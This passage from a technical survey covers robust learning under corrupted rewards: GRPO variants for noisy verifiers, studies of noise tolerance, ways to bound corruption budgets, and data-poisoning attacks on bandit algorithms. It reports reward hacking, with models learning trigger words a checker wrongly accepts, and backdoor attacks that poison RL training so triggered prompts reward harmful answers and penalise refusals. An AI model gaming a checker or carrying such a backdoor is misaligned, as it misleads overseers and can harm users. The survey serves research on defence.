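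In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from an existing dataset. False rewards therefore cannot stop it from gathering more data, but it also cannot correct its errors by trying an action again. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values from the dataset and then imitates the better actions in it. Corrupted transitions give the value targets heavy tails, so the paper's version, Robust IQL, fits the Q-values with Huber's loss instead of squared error. It also trains several Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, which is cautious where the networks disagree but less extreme than taking the lowest estimate.

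### Scoring each answer against its group

A language model has billions of parameters, which puts SEVER's matrix out of reach. The methods below instead work on the handful of rewards that belong to one prompt. They modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker can score each answer automatically. For every prompt, the model writes G answers and the checker gives each a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not. The advantage of answer i is

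Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong. With correct rewards the advantages are all 0, and the model learns nothing from this prompt. If the checker wrongly accepts one answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so this answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. In a group with four accepted and four rejected answers, an accepted answer gets only +1. GRPO therefore reacts most strongly to a false reward on problems that the model almost never solves.

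The share of rewards that are false is also highest on such problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, about five in six accepted answers are wrong.

### MC-GRPO: a median for small groups

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the group mean with a median to reduce noise in small groups. Its experiments include no attacker. If four answers earn 0, 0, 0.5 and 2, the mean is 0.625, so the third answer gets a negative advantage although it beats half of the group. Kim found that such sign errors are most common in groups of two or four. In a separate test, reversing the sign of 5% of the advantages lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

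MC-GRPO generates G + 1 answers, where G is even, so that one of them has the median reward. It subtracts this median from every reward and divides by the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. The median answer then has an advantage of 0, and the algorithm leaves it out and updates on the other G answers.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of GRPO and then MC-GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and the harder MATH-500.

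| Model and test | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

The gain mostly shrinks as the groups grow, as one would expect if the cause is a noisy mean. Training took 6–26% longer. To check that the extra answer was not responsible, Kim also ran GRPO with one more answer per group, keeping the mean and dropping the answer with the smallest advantage. For Qwen3-1.7B with G = 2 this reached 79.7%, far below MC-GRPO's 83.5%. (Kim gives the number of answers behind that 83.5% as three in one place and four in another.)

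### A false 1 looks like a true one

The median does not protect against the false reward in the example. With a ninth answer, also wrong and scored 0, the median is 0 and the falsely accepted answer is still above it, with an even larger advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the number of answers is odd, more than half of the rewards equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is always 0 and the formula divides by the tiny constant alone. If that constant is 0.0001, the advantage is 10,000. This does not necessarily break training, because common optimisers largely cancel a scale factor that all updates share. But the eight other answers have an advantage of 0, so the update reinforces only the false success.

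Trimming the highest and lowest reward would remove the false 1. It would also remove the 1 from a group in which the model has solved a hard problem for the first time, and those rare successes are the most important for training. The two groups contain the same rewards, so no estimator that uses only the rewards can tell them apart.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) accept this trade-off in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward is flipped with probability p and multiplies a group's advantages by a weight that is smaller when nearly all its rewards agree. With p = 0.1, the weight for a group with one success in eight is 0.42, which reduces the success's advantage from +2.65 to +1.11. With p = 0.15, the weight is 0, because that many flips would on average produce more than one false success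 in eight. The model then learns nothing from such groups, whether the success is real or not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 56.0% accuracy on four benchmarks when trained with S-GRPO, compared with 51.5% with GRPO.

### Correcting for estimated flip rates

If single false rewards are impossible to spot, a designer can still estimate how often they occur. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. They replace the observed reward r with

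(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

For ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected reward then averages 1 for a right answer (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and 0 for a wrong one, as it would with a perfect checker.

This correction has no effect by itself in GRPO, because it shifts and scales all rewards in the same way, and GRPO removes any shift or scaling when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards, which they get by subtracting the variance due to flips.

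They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When all prompts share a single pair of rates, the correction multiplies every advantage in Dr. GRPO by the same number, 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). The answers keep the same ranking, but the strength of the rewards changes relative to the KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model close to the original one.

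The table shows each method applied to the group of eight with one accepted answer. The numbers are the same whether or not that answer is correct.

| Method | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| MC-GRPO, with a ninth answer scored 0 | 1 divided by the tiny constant | 0 |
| S-GRPO, p = 0.1 | +1.11 | −0.16 |
| S-GRPO, p = 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
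| Noise-corrected GRPO, ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2 | +4.85 | −0.69 |

Noise-corrected GRPO strengthens the false success in this group because it is designed to be correct on average over many groups, not to limit the damage in any one of them.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the checker's error rates by setting aside 20% of the training problems, turning half of their correct answers into wrong ones, and counting the checker's mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. With this model as the checker, the correction raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B trained with Dr. GRPO from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain with a real reward model. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

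Some of these results are hard to attribute to the correction. With artificial flips of 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a stronger reward relative to the KL penalty would be a simpler explanation. They also tested GRPO with the corrected rewards and the ordinary standard deviation. By their argument, this should be equivalent to no correction, yet in one comparison its accuracy was 72.8%, against 76.5% without correction. If chance can cause a difference of 3.7 points, the full correction's 2.7-point gain in the same comparison is weak evidence that it helps.

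### How much reward noise training tolerates

Random flips are a mild form of corruption because they affect all answers alike. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat types of answers as the arms of a bandit and derive how GRPO changes the share p of wrong answers to a prompt:

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σₚ) · p²(1 − p)², where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here σₚ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. While J is positive, the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and p falls towards 0. Noise only slows the fall. At J = 0 learning stops, and below 0 it reverses. If the checker rejects 40% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.2, so the model should still learn. In experiments on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

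The analysis predicts that noise does not change the final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise does change it if training includes a KL penalty of fixed strength, because the weaker reward signal then leaves the trained model closer to the original.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped 40% of the rewards for mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% of rewards flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the theory does not predict.

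Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that such training is robust. Their main evidence comes from a different dataset, by Shao and colleagues, in which every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. Models trained on it had lost less than 5 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct, in some cases because the problem had several valid solutions. They then screened the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and excluded 16.4% of it.

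Trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data, and 8.5–10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Real mistakes did similar harm. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5.7–12.1 points less accurate.

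The mislabelled answers do not explain the result of Lv and colleagues, who flipped rewards and did not use that dataset. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers do not make errors at random. If a reference answer is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. In the screened dataset, these wrong answers came from the model itself, so it already tended to produce them, and it earned 149% more reward when training on that dataset than on clean data.

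This also explains why a correction based on flip rates fails there. Zhu and Kang tested PGFC, a correction similar to that of El Mansouri and colleagues, with half of the reference answers wrong, and supplied the exact noise rates. Neither PGFC nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO, and all stayed 3.1–7.3 points below clean training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the related objection that flip rates suit labels from a fixed list of classes, whereas a mathematics problem has no fixed list of possible wrong answers.

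The measured results differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards flipped, and Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of only 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and most of its results stayed close to those of clean training with up to 30% of answers wrong. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50% on graph problems. The effect of noisy rewards therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the kind of noise.

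The effect of flipped rewards also depends on whether the rewards for all answers to a question are flipped together or each is flipped independently. Lv and colleagues flipped them together. In GRPO, eight wrong answers that all receive a 1 cause no update, because their rewards are equal. If each reward is flipped independently with probability 10%, the chance that eight wrong answers include at least one false success is 57%, and each group that does reinforces a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Plesner that fit this explanation. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0–4.7 points.

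Results differ even for individual flips. Shen and colleagues found that GRPO learned nothing useful in 100 steps with 20% of rewards flipped. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) flipped 25% of rewards, and GRPO still raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 from 54.0% to 75.2% in 200 steps. Their algorithm, which uses the reward to train an implicit value estimate, reached 78.2%. Each algorithm was run once.

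### False rewards that the model can trigger

All these flip rates stay fixed while the model learns. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate matters less than whether the model can learn to produce answers the checker wrongly accepts. In one experiment they describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include it, and its accuracy on simple arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another case, a language-model judge tended to accept typical opening phrases, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

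In these cases an error rate that is low at the start of training may not stay low, because each time the trigger earns a reward, the model learns to produce it more often. Once most answers in a group contain the trigger, most of the group's rewards are false, and so is their median. This resembles an attack concentrated on one arm of a bandit, but it happens without an attacker.

An attacker can also plan it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes such an attack on training with automatic checkers. A small amount of poisoned training data causes the model to earn rewards for harmful responses and lose them for refusals when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers training on human preferences, where falsified labels teach the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests that contain a trigger. It describes GRPO with rule-based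 rewards as essentially robust to this attack, because the training uses no outside preference labels. But such training can still be attacked through the training data and the reward rule, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*. A robust baseline would not help against that attack either, because if the rule rewards every harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the false rewards agree and none is an outlier.

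## Setting the assumed amount of corruption

Almost every defence described so far takes the amount of corruption as an input. crUCB needs the trimmed share α, CRIMED and Robust Async-Q need a value for ε, and CW-OFUL needs the budget C. med-E-UCB uses the median and needs no such input, but its guarantee holds only if the true corruption probability is below a limit that depends on the gaps. The designer has to get the amount of corruption from outside the data, because an attacker can make false rewards look genuine.

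### Why the data cannot supply the number

Agrawal and colleagues prove that no useful confidence interval for an arm's true mean exists unless the designer knows an upper bound below 1/2 on ε, the fraction of corrupted rewards. Suppose an arm's honest rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker replaces half of them with draws from a Gaussian with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. In a second arm the two distributions are swapped, so the true mean is 5 and the attacker's draws have mean 0. Both arms have the same distribution of observed rewards, so an interval that is valid for both must contain 0 and 5. The same argument works for any number in place of 5, so a valid interval would have to be infinitely wide.

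To guarantee logarithmic regret, an algorithm needs an upper bound on ε that is strictly below 1/2. The bound can be loose, so the algorithm doesn't need the exact value of ε. Knowing only that ε is below 1/2 isn't enough, because the distance between means that an attacker can hide grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. By the formula for the minimum distinction gap, an attacker with ε = 0.497 can make two Gaussian arms look identical when their means are five standard deviations apart.

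With a loose bound, one might hope for an interval that becomes narrower when the data happen to be clean. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, construct one for Gaussian rewards when ε is at most 0.05. Its width is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

and no valid interval can shrink faster. Even without a single false reward, the width falls only with the square root of log n. Clean data could also come from an arm with a slightly different mean and a few well-placed false rewards, and the two cases differ only in the extreme tails, where there is little data. If the honest rewards follow a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, the width doesn't shrink at all.

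Treating the upper bound on the amount of corruption as the true value works better in practice. On clean data, Luo and Gao's adaptive 95% interval is about 1.6σ wide after 1,000 rewards and 0.9σ after a million. Their formula for an ordinary interval around the median, with ε set to 0.05, gives widths of 0.48σ and 0.26σ at the same sample sizes. The adaptive interval is narrower only at sample sizes too large to collect in practice.

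*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same logarithmic penalty when the unknown mean is a vector of d numbers. It also shows that a broad class of algorithms would need d^m samples, up to constants in the exponent, to shrink the confidence region to a width of order 1/√m.

For clicks, the data cannot narrow the interval at all, because a list of 0s and 1s contains no information beyond the share of 1s. If that share is 50% and ε is at most 0.05, the true click rate can be anywhere from 47.4% to 52.6%, however long the list is. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) studies observations that each count the successes in several trials, where an unknown ε also makes valid intervals much harder to construct.

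### Too low or too high

If α is below the actual share of false rewards, trimming leaves some of them in, and the error they cause can be arbitrarily large if their size is unlimited.

If α is too high, the learner throws away good data and explores for longer. The margin in crUCB contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α), so raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 makes it 1.5 times as wide. The learner then needs 2.25 times as many pulls to separate two arms. At α = 0.4 it needs about 20 times as many as at α = 0.05.

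Niss and Tewari tested how sensitive crUCB is to wrong settings, using the simulated ratings from 0 to 10 described earlier. Overestimating α or slightly underestimating it had little effect on regret. Assuming a small amount of corruption when there was none increased regret only slightly. The bound σ₀ on the spread of honest rewards had a much larger effect. Setting it too high could noticeably increase regret, while setting it too low could reduce regret.

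The formula for the margin explains most of this. Doubling σ₀ doubles the margin, while doubling α from 0.05 to 0.1 widens it by only 12.5%. A low α was also fairly harmless with these ratings. At ε = 0.1, even if every false rating were a 0 for the best arm and a 10 for the others, the ordinary averages would be 8.1 and 8.2, so false ratings that survive trimming can hardly change the order. These tests support a generous α, but they are not evidence that a low α is safe when false rewards can be arbitrarily large.

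### Where a bound can come from

The most direct way to set the assumed amount of corruption is to audit a random sample of past rewards against a trusted record. If 8 out of 300 are false, the estimated rate is 2.7%, but the designer should assume the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 4.8%. If none is false, the limit is still about 1%.

Where no trusted record exists, someone can measure part of the data twice. The second measurement must cover the same event, such as a recount of the same dead mites, because a new reward from the same arm would differ even without an error. Published rates can suggest a starting value, but they are a weaker substitute because they vary with the population. Niss and Tewari cite survey estimates ranging from 1% to 30% and say that choosing α may require a separate study.

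As with per-arm caps, the assumed share of corrupted rewards, α, must also be higher than the audited bound, because an arm can by chance receive more false rewards than average. For a bound of 5%, an α of 0.1 is reasonable, because an arm with 100 rewards has only about a 1% chance of containing more than ten false ones at that rate. An audit of pooled traffic can miss corruption concentrated on one arm. An ad with 1% of the views contributes about three rewards to a sample of 300, so the designer should sample each arm separately and include its first rewards.

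None of these sources gives a bound on a deliberate attacker, because past error rates reflect careless people or attackers who had less to gain. A competitor who learns that the platform trims 10% of ratings can falsify 15%. The bound has to come from what the attack requires. If a platform accepts one rating per verified account and a competitor can control at most 50 accounts, the competitor can submit at most 50 false ratings. With ratings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the corruption budget is C = 50. This bound holds for any strategy, but it limits the total corruption rather than the share on each arm, so it requires a different kind of algorithm.

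### A known budget: widen the margins

When C is known and rewards are bounded, the learner can keep the ordinary mean. A total change of C moves the mean of N rewards by at most C/N, so it is enough to add C/N to the margin. SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius) pulls every remaining arm once per pass and drops arm k when

mean of k < highest mean − 2 · ( √( log(2KT/δ) / Nₖ ) + C/Nₖ )

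Lykouris and colleagues introduced this rule for the medium adversary, and Wang and colleagues showed that it also works against a strong one. The rule is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by seeing which arm was chosen before corrupting the reward.

Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.2, with T = 100,000, δ = 0.01 and C = 50. If the observed gap equals the true one, the learner drops the worse arm after about 1,750 pulls without the extra term and about 2,660 with it, which adds about 180 to the regret. The extra term also prevents any arm from being dropped before each has at least 226 pulls. If the attacker uses the whole corruption budget on the best arm's first pulls, the wider margin covers the resulting error.

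The regret of SE-WR is at most of order Σ log T/Δₖ + KC. The gap doesn't appear in the second term because the wider margin adds pulls in proportion to C/Δ, and each pull increases the regret by Δ. Lykouris and colleagues first stated the bound with C/Δ and remarked later in the same paper that the gap could be removed. Against a strong adversary, no algorithm can improve on the order of KC.

As with CW-OFUL, regret can be linear in T if the true budget is larger than the assumed one. If the true budget is smaller, the regret bound still depends on the assumed value. Kim and colleagues likewise note that overestimating C in their algorithm for click-type rewards keeps the guarantee valid but can raise the regret bound.

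### An unknown budget: let chance dilute the attack

The learner does not need a value for C against a medium adversary, who has to commit before the learner draws an arm. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of active arm elimination in parallel and use some of them only rarely. A copy that the learner uses in one round out of 64 receives on average 1/64 of the corruption, which is less than one unit if the attacker's budget C′ is 50.

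Their algorithm has about log₂ T copies, called layers. In each round it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and any probability left over goes to layer 1. It then pulls an arm that this layer has not eliminated and updates only this layer's averages. The first layers learn quickly but are easy to mislead, while later layers are slow and reliable. When a layer eliminates an arm, all faster layers drop it too, so a reliable layer eventually corrects the unreliable ones. The regret is at most of order

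Σₐ ( KC′ log(KT/δ) + log T ) / Δₐ · log(KT/δ)

summed over the inferior arms. In the two-arm example, layer 6 is the first that dilutes 50 units to less than one. It needs about 2,500 pulls of each arm to eliminate the worse one, and since the learner uses it in one round out of 64, this takes about 320,000 rounds. SE-WR, which knows C, needs about 5,300.

BARBAR, by Gupta and colleagues, replaces the layers with epochs of increasing length:

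1. Start with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm.
2. In each epoch, allot λ/(estimated gap)² pulls to each arm, and draw arms at random in these proportions.
3. At the end of epoch m, estimate the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone, but never set one below 2^(−m).

The learner still pulls bad-looking arms sometimes in every epoch, so it can correct a wrong estimate, and false rewards directly affect only the next epoch's estimates. Choosing arms at random protects those that are rarely pulled. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the attacker changes one arm's rewards by 50 in total. If the learner pulls that arm 1% of the time, it sees a total change of 0.5 on average over 100 pulls, an error of 0.005. If it pulls the arm half the time, it sees a total change of 25 over 5,000 pulls, which is the same error.

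BARBAR's regret is at most of order KC′ + Σ (log T/Δₐ) · log((K/δ) log T), so corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. But the constants make the algorithm very slow to learn. With two arms, λ is above 10,000, and if the gap between the arms is 0.2, BARBAR pulls both equally often for about the first 440,000 rounds. Using it on shorter runs requires a smaller λ, for which the proof no longer holds.

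The factor K arises because the attacker can make BARBAR's next epoch longer by distorting the gap estimates. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of each epoch in advance and give the spare pulls to the arm that did best in the previous one. Their algorithm, BARBAT, has regret of order

C′ + Σ log T · log(KT)/Δₐ + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ

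where Δ is the smallest gap. It doesn't need to know T. In the two-arm example it would begin to favour the better arm after about 146,000 rounds, a third of BARBAR's time.

Tsallis-Inf, one of the algorithms Niss and Tewari tested, has a bound of C′ + Σ log T/Δₐ, which is better by a logarithmic factor. Hu and Chen say that algorithms of this type must solve an optimisation problem in every round and are hard to extend to several learners working in parallel. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also covers the case where the budget is unknown. Its attacker knows the learner's probability of choosing each arm but not which arm is drawn.

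In linear contextual bandits, not knowing the corruption budget can weaken the guarantee far more. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* cites a bound by Wei and colleagues that contains a d⁴C′ term when the available actions change arbitrarily, where d is the number of features and C′ measures the corruption. The corresponding term for independent contexts is d^(3/2)·C′. With ten features, the first term is 10,000 per unit of corruption and the second is about 32.

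### When the attacker sees the arm first

All the methods in the last section rely on random choices, but a strong adversary can see each choice before corrupting the reward. In the BARBAR epoch above, it would put all 50 units of corruption into the 100 rounds in which the learner pulls the rare arm, raising the error from 0.005 to 0.5.

The layers fail in a similar way. The attacker first makes the fast layers eliminate the best arm, which takes little corruption. From then on, only slower layers pull that arm, so the attacker can tell from each pull that a slow layer is in use. The attacker changes the reward in exactly those rounds, and the slow layer receives the full corruption instead of a small share.

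Wang and colleagues therefore build on SE-WR with an algorithm called PE-WR. It works in phases that double in length and pulls every remaining arm equally often within a phase. It assumes a large corruption budget in the short early phases and later halves that budget each phase. In the two-arm example, the assumed budget starts at 158 and falls below 50 in a phase with 1,024 pulls per arm. By then, 50 units of corruption can shift a mean by less than 0.05, so the attacker can only make the learner drop the best arm in favour of one that is almost as good. The regret is at most of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms.

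A second algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs copies of SE-WR-Stop, a variant of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls. The copies assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and another bandit algorithm learns which copy to use. The regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on which selection algorithm is used. The paper's lemma and theorem are inconsistent about which algorithm gives which bound. The random selection calls for some caution because, as Kim and colleagues point out, COBE, a related selection method by Wei and colleagues, requires the attacker to fix the corruption before the learner draws a copy.

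The table compares the terms that depend on the budget, leaving out constants and logarithms. The example again has two arms, a gap of 0.2, 100,000 rounds and a budget of 50.

| Algorithm | Needs a value for the budget | Attacker | Term that depends on the budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR | Yes | Strong | KC | 100 |
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | No | Medium | KC′ · Σ 1/Δₐ | 500 |
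| BARBAR | No | Medium | KC′ | 100 |
| BARBAT | No | Medium | C′ | 50 |
| PE-WR | No | Strong | KC² | 5,000 |
| MS-SE-WR | No | Strong | KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 31,600 or 21,500 |

A learner that never pulled the better arm would have a regret of 20,000, so the bounds for MS-SE-WR give no useful guarantee for a run of this length.

PE-WR's squared term is unavoidable for an algorithm whose regret without an attack is of order √T. But a designer who knows T can get the same guarantee more simply, by assuming a fixed budget as for CW-OFUL. With a suitable stopping point, SE-WR-Stop has regret of order √(KT log T) + KC, whatever the gaps. If the designer sets C to √(T/K), the second term is no larger than the first, so regret stays of order √(KT log T) under any attack up to that size. For larger attacks PE-WR's bound exceeds T, so it gives no guarantee there either. In the example √(T/K) is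 about 224, and with C set to this value, plain SE-WR drops the worse arm after about 5,300 pulls instead of 1,750, which adds about 700 to its regret.

### Which quantity can be bounded?

The choice of algorithm depends on what the designer can limit in the application:

1. **The share of false rewards on each arm.** Audits can establish this when errors are accidental. A robust estimator fits, with α well above the audited limit. If honest rewards have a narrow known range, clipping may be enough.
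2. **The attacker's total.** Limits on accounts, devices or ratings per user can establish this for bounded rewards. SE-WR fits, or CW-OFUL if rewards depend on features.
3. **Neither, but the attacker has to act before the learner draws an arm.** BARBAT or Tsallis-Inf fits, provided the run is long enough.
4. **Neither, and the attacker may see the arm first.** SE-WR-Stop with C = √(T/K) is a sensible default for bounded rewards, but a larger attack can still make the regret linear.

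## How targeted attacks get past robust updates

The robust algorithms med-E-UCB, HuberUCB and CRIMED keep regret logarithmic even when a constant share of rewards is false. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) seem to contradict this. They prove that an attacker can make a standard bandit algorithm choose a bad arm in almost all of T rounds by changing the rewards by a total amount of order log T.

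The results are compatible because they concern different attackers. The guarantees for robust algorithms assume that chance decides which rewards are false, so about the same fraction of each arm's rewards is false. The two attack papers assume an adversary who sees each pull and can falsify all the rewards of one arm while leaving the others alone.

### A million rounds and 2,800 false rewards

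Suppose a run has a million rounds and two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The attacker lowers every reward from the better arm by 0.2, so the learner observes means of 0.7 and 0.8. With a margin of √(2 log T/n), UCB's index for the better arm drops below 0.8 after about 2,800 pulls. The worse arm's index stays above 0.8, so the learner pulls that arm in nearly all the remaining rounds and loses 0.1 each time. The attacker lowers rewards by a total of about 550 and causes a regret of nearly 100,000.

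The attacker changes about 2,800 rewards, less than 0.3% of those in the run, but these are all of the rewards from the better arm. If each reward were instead false with probability 10%, about 100,000 would be false, 36 times as many, but these would include only about 280 of the better arm's first 2,800 rewards.

A robust estimator does not help, because if all of an arm's rewards fall by 0.2, so do their median, trimmed mean, median of means and Huber estimate. The spread of the rewards stays the same and none of them is an outlier. The learner sees exactly what it would see if the true means were 0.7 and 0.8, in which case pulling the second arm would be right.

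With the settings from its experiments, med-E-UCB would pull the better arm about 5,500 times before abandoning it, because its margin is wider. The attacker would then have to change rewards by a total of about 1,100. The scheduled pulls don't prevent this, because the schedule requires only 56 pulls per arm by round one million and the attacker can falsify those too. Clipping doesn't stop the attack either, because if rewards are 0 or 1, the attacker can get the same result by changing two in nine of the better arm's 1s to 0s.

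### Larger changes can cost less in total

Jun and colleagues consider an attacker who subtracts a constant from every reward except those of a preferred arm. They prove that the attack works if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the other arms and the preferred arm, and fails if it is smaller. The table shows the effect on UCB in the two-arm example.

| Reduction per reward | Pulls of the better arm | Total cost of the attack | Regret |
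|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 989,000 | 49,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 2,800 | 550 | 99,700 |
| 0.3 | 690 | 210 | 99,900 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 86 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 39 | 100,000 |

A reduction of 0.05 leaves the better arm ahead, so the learner keeps pulling it and the attacker has to alter the reward in almost every round for little effect. Above 0.1, larger reductions make the learner stop pulling that arm sooner, which lowers the total amount the attacker has to subtract. If rewards have no known range, lowering the first reward by 5.4 is enough, as in the early attacks on UCB.

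If the attacker instead raised the rival's rewards by just over 0.1, the changes would add up to about 100,000, because the attacker would have to make them in almost every round.

The attacker does not need to know the true means, because it sees the unaltered rewards and can estimate the means from them. For two arms whose means differ by 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Jun and colleagues' theorem bounds the total change the attacker makes to the rewards when attacking UCB at about 50 over a million rounds, with a success probability of 95%. For a run a million times longer, the bound rises only to about 86.

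Their attacks are designed for UCB and ε-greedy. Liu and Shroff give an attack that works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm it is. The attacker estimates how much better each arm is than the one it wants chosen, adds a margin for uncertainty, and subtracts the total from that arm's rewards. The attack therefore also works against robust algorithms that have logarithmic regret on the altered problem.

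Liu and Shroff simulated this attack on two arms over 100,000 rounds, with 100 repetitions. UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling (which picks arms according to their estimated probability of being best) all ended up mostly pulling the worse arm. Of the three, UCB required the most reward manipulation, because it kept exploring the arm that the attacker had made look bad.

They also studied learners that update only at intervals, such as a news site that collects clicks by day and retrains at night. An attacker with access to the stored rewards can calculate the smallest change to them that makes the learner prefer a particular arm in the next round. In 1,000 simulated datasets with five arms and 1,000 rewards each, the attack always worked. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson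 sampling and less than 2% for UCB.

Attacking UCB takes less corruption (total change to the rewards) when the attacker knows the algorithm. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that corruption of order √(log T) is enough if the number of arms and the gaps are fixed, and that no attack can do much better. Between a million and a trillion rounds, √(log T) rises only from 3.7 to 5.3. Attacking ε-greedy takes corruption of at least order Δ log T, because its random exploration keeps pulling the better arm and the attacker has to falsify those rewards.

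### Low regret makes an attack cheap

These results extend to any learner. Suppose the attacker lowers every reward from the best arm by 2Δ, where Δ is the gap to the second-best arm. The best arm now looks worse than the second-best by Δ. If the learner's expected regret on this altered problem is R, it pulls the best arm at most R/Δ times on average. The attacker changes the reward by 2Δ on each of these pulls, so the expected total change is at most 2R. In the other rounds the learner loses at least Δ, so its true expected regret over T rounds is at least ΔT − R.

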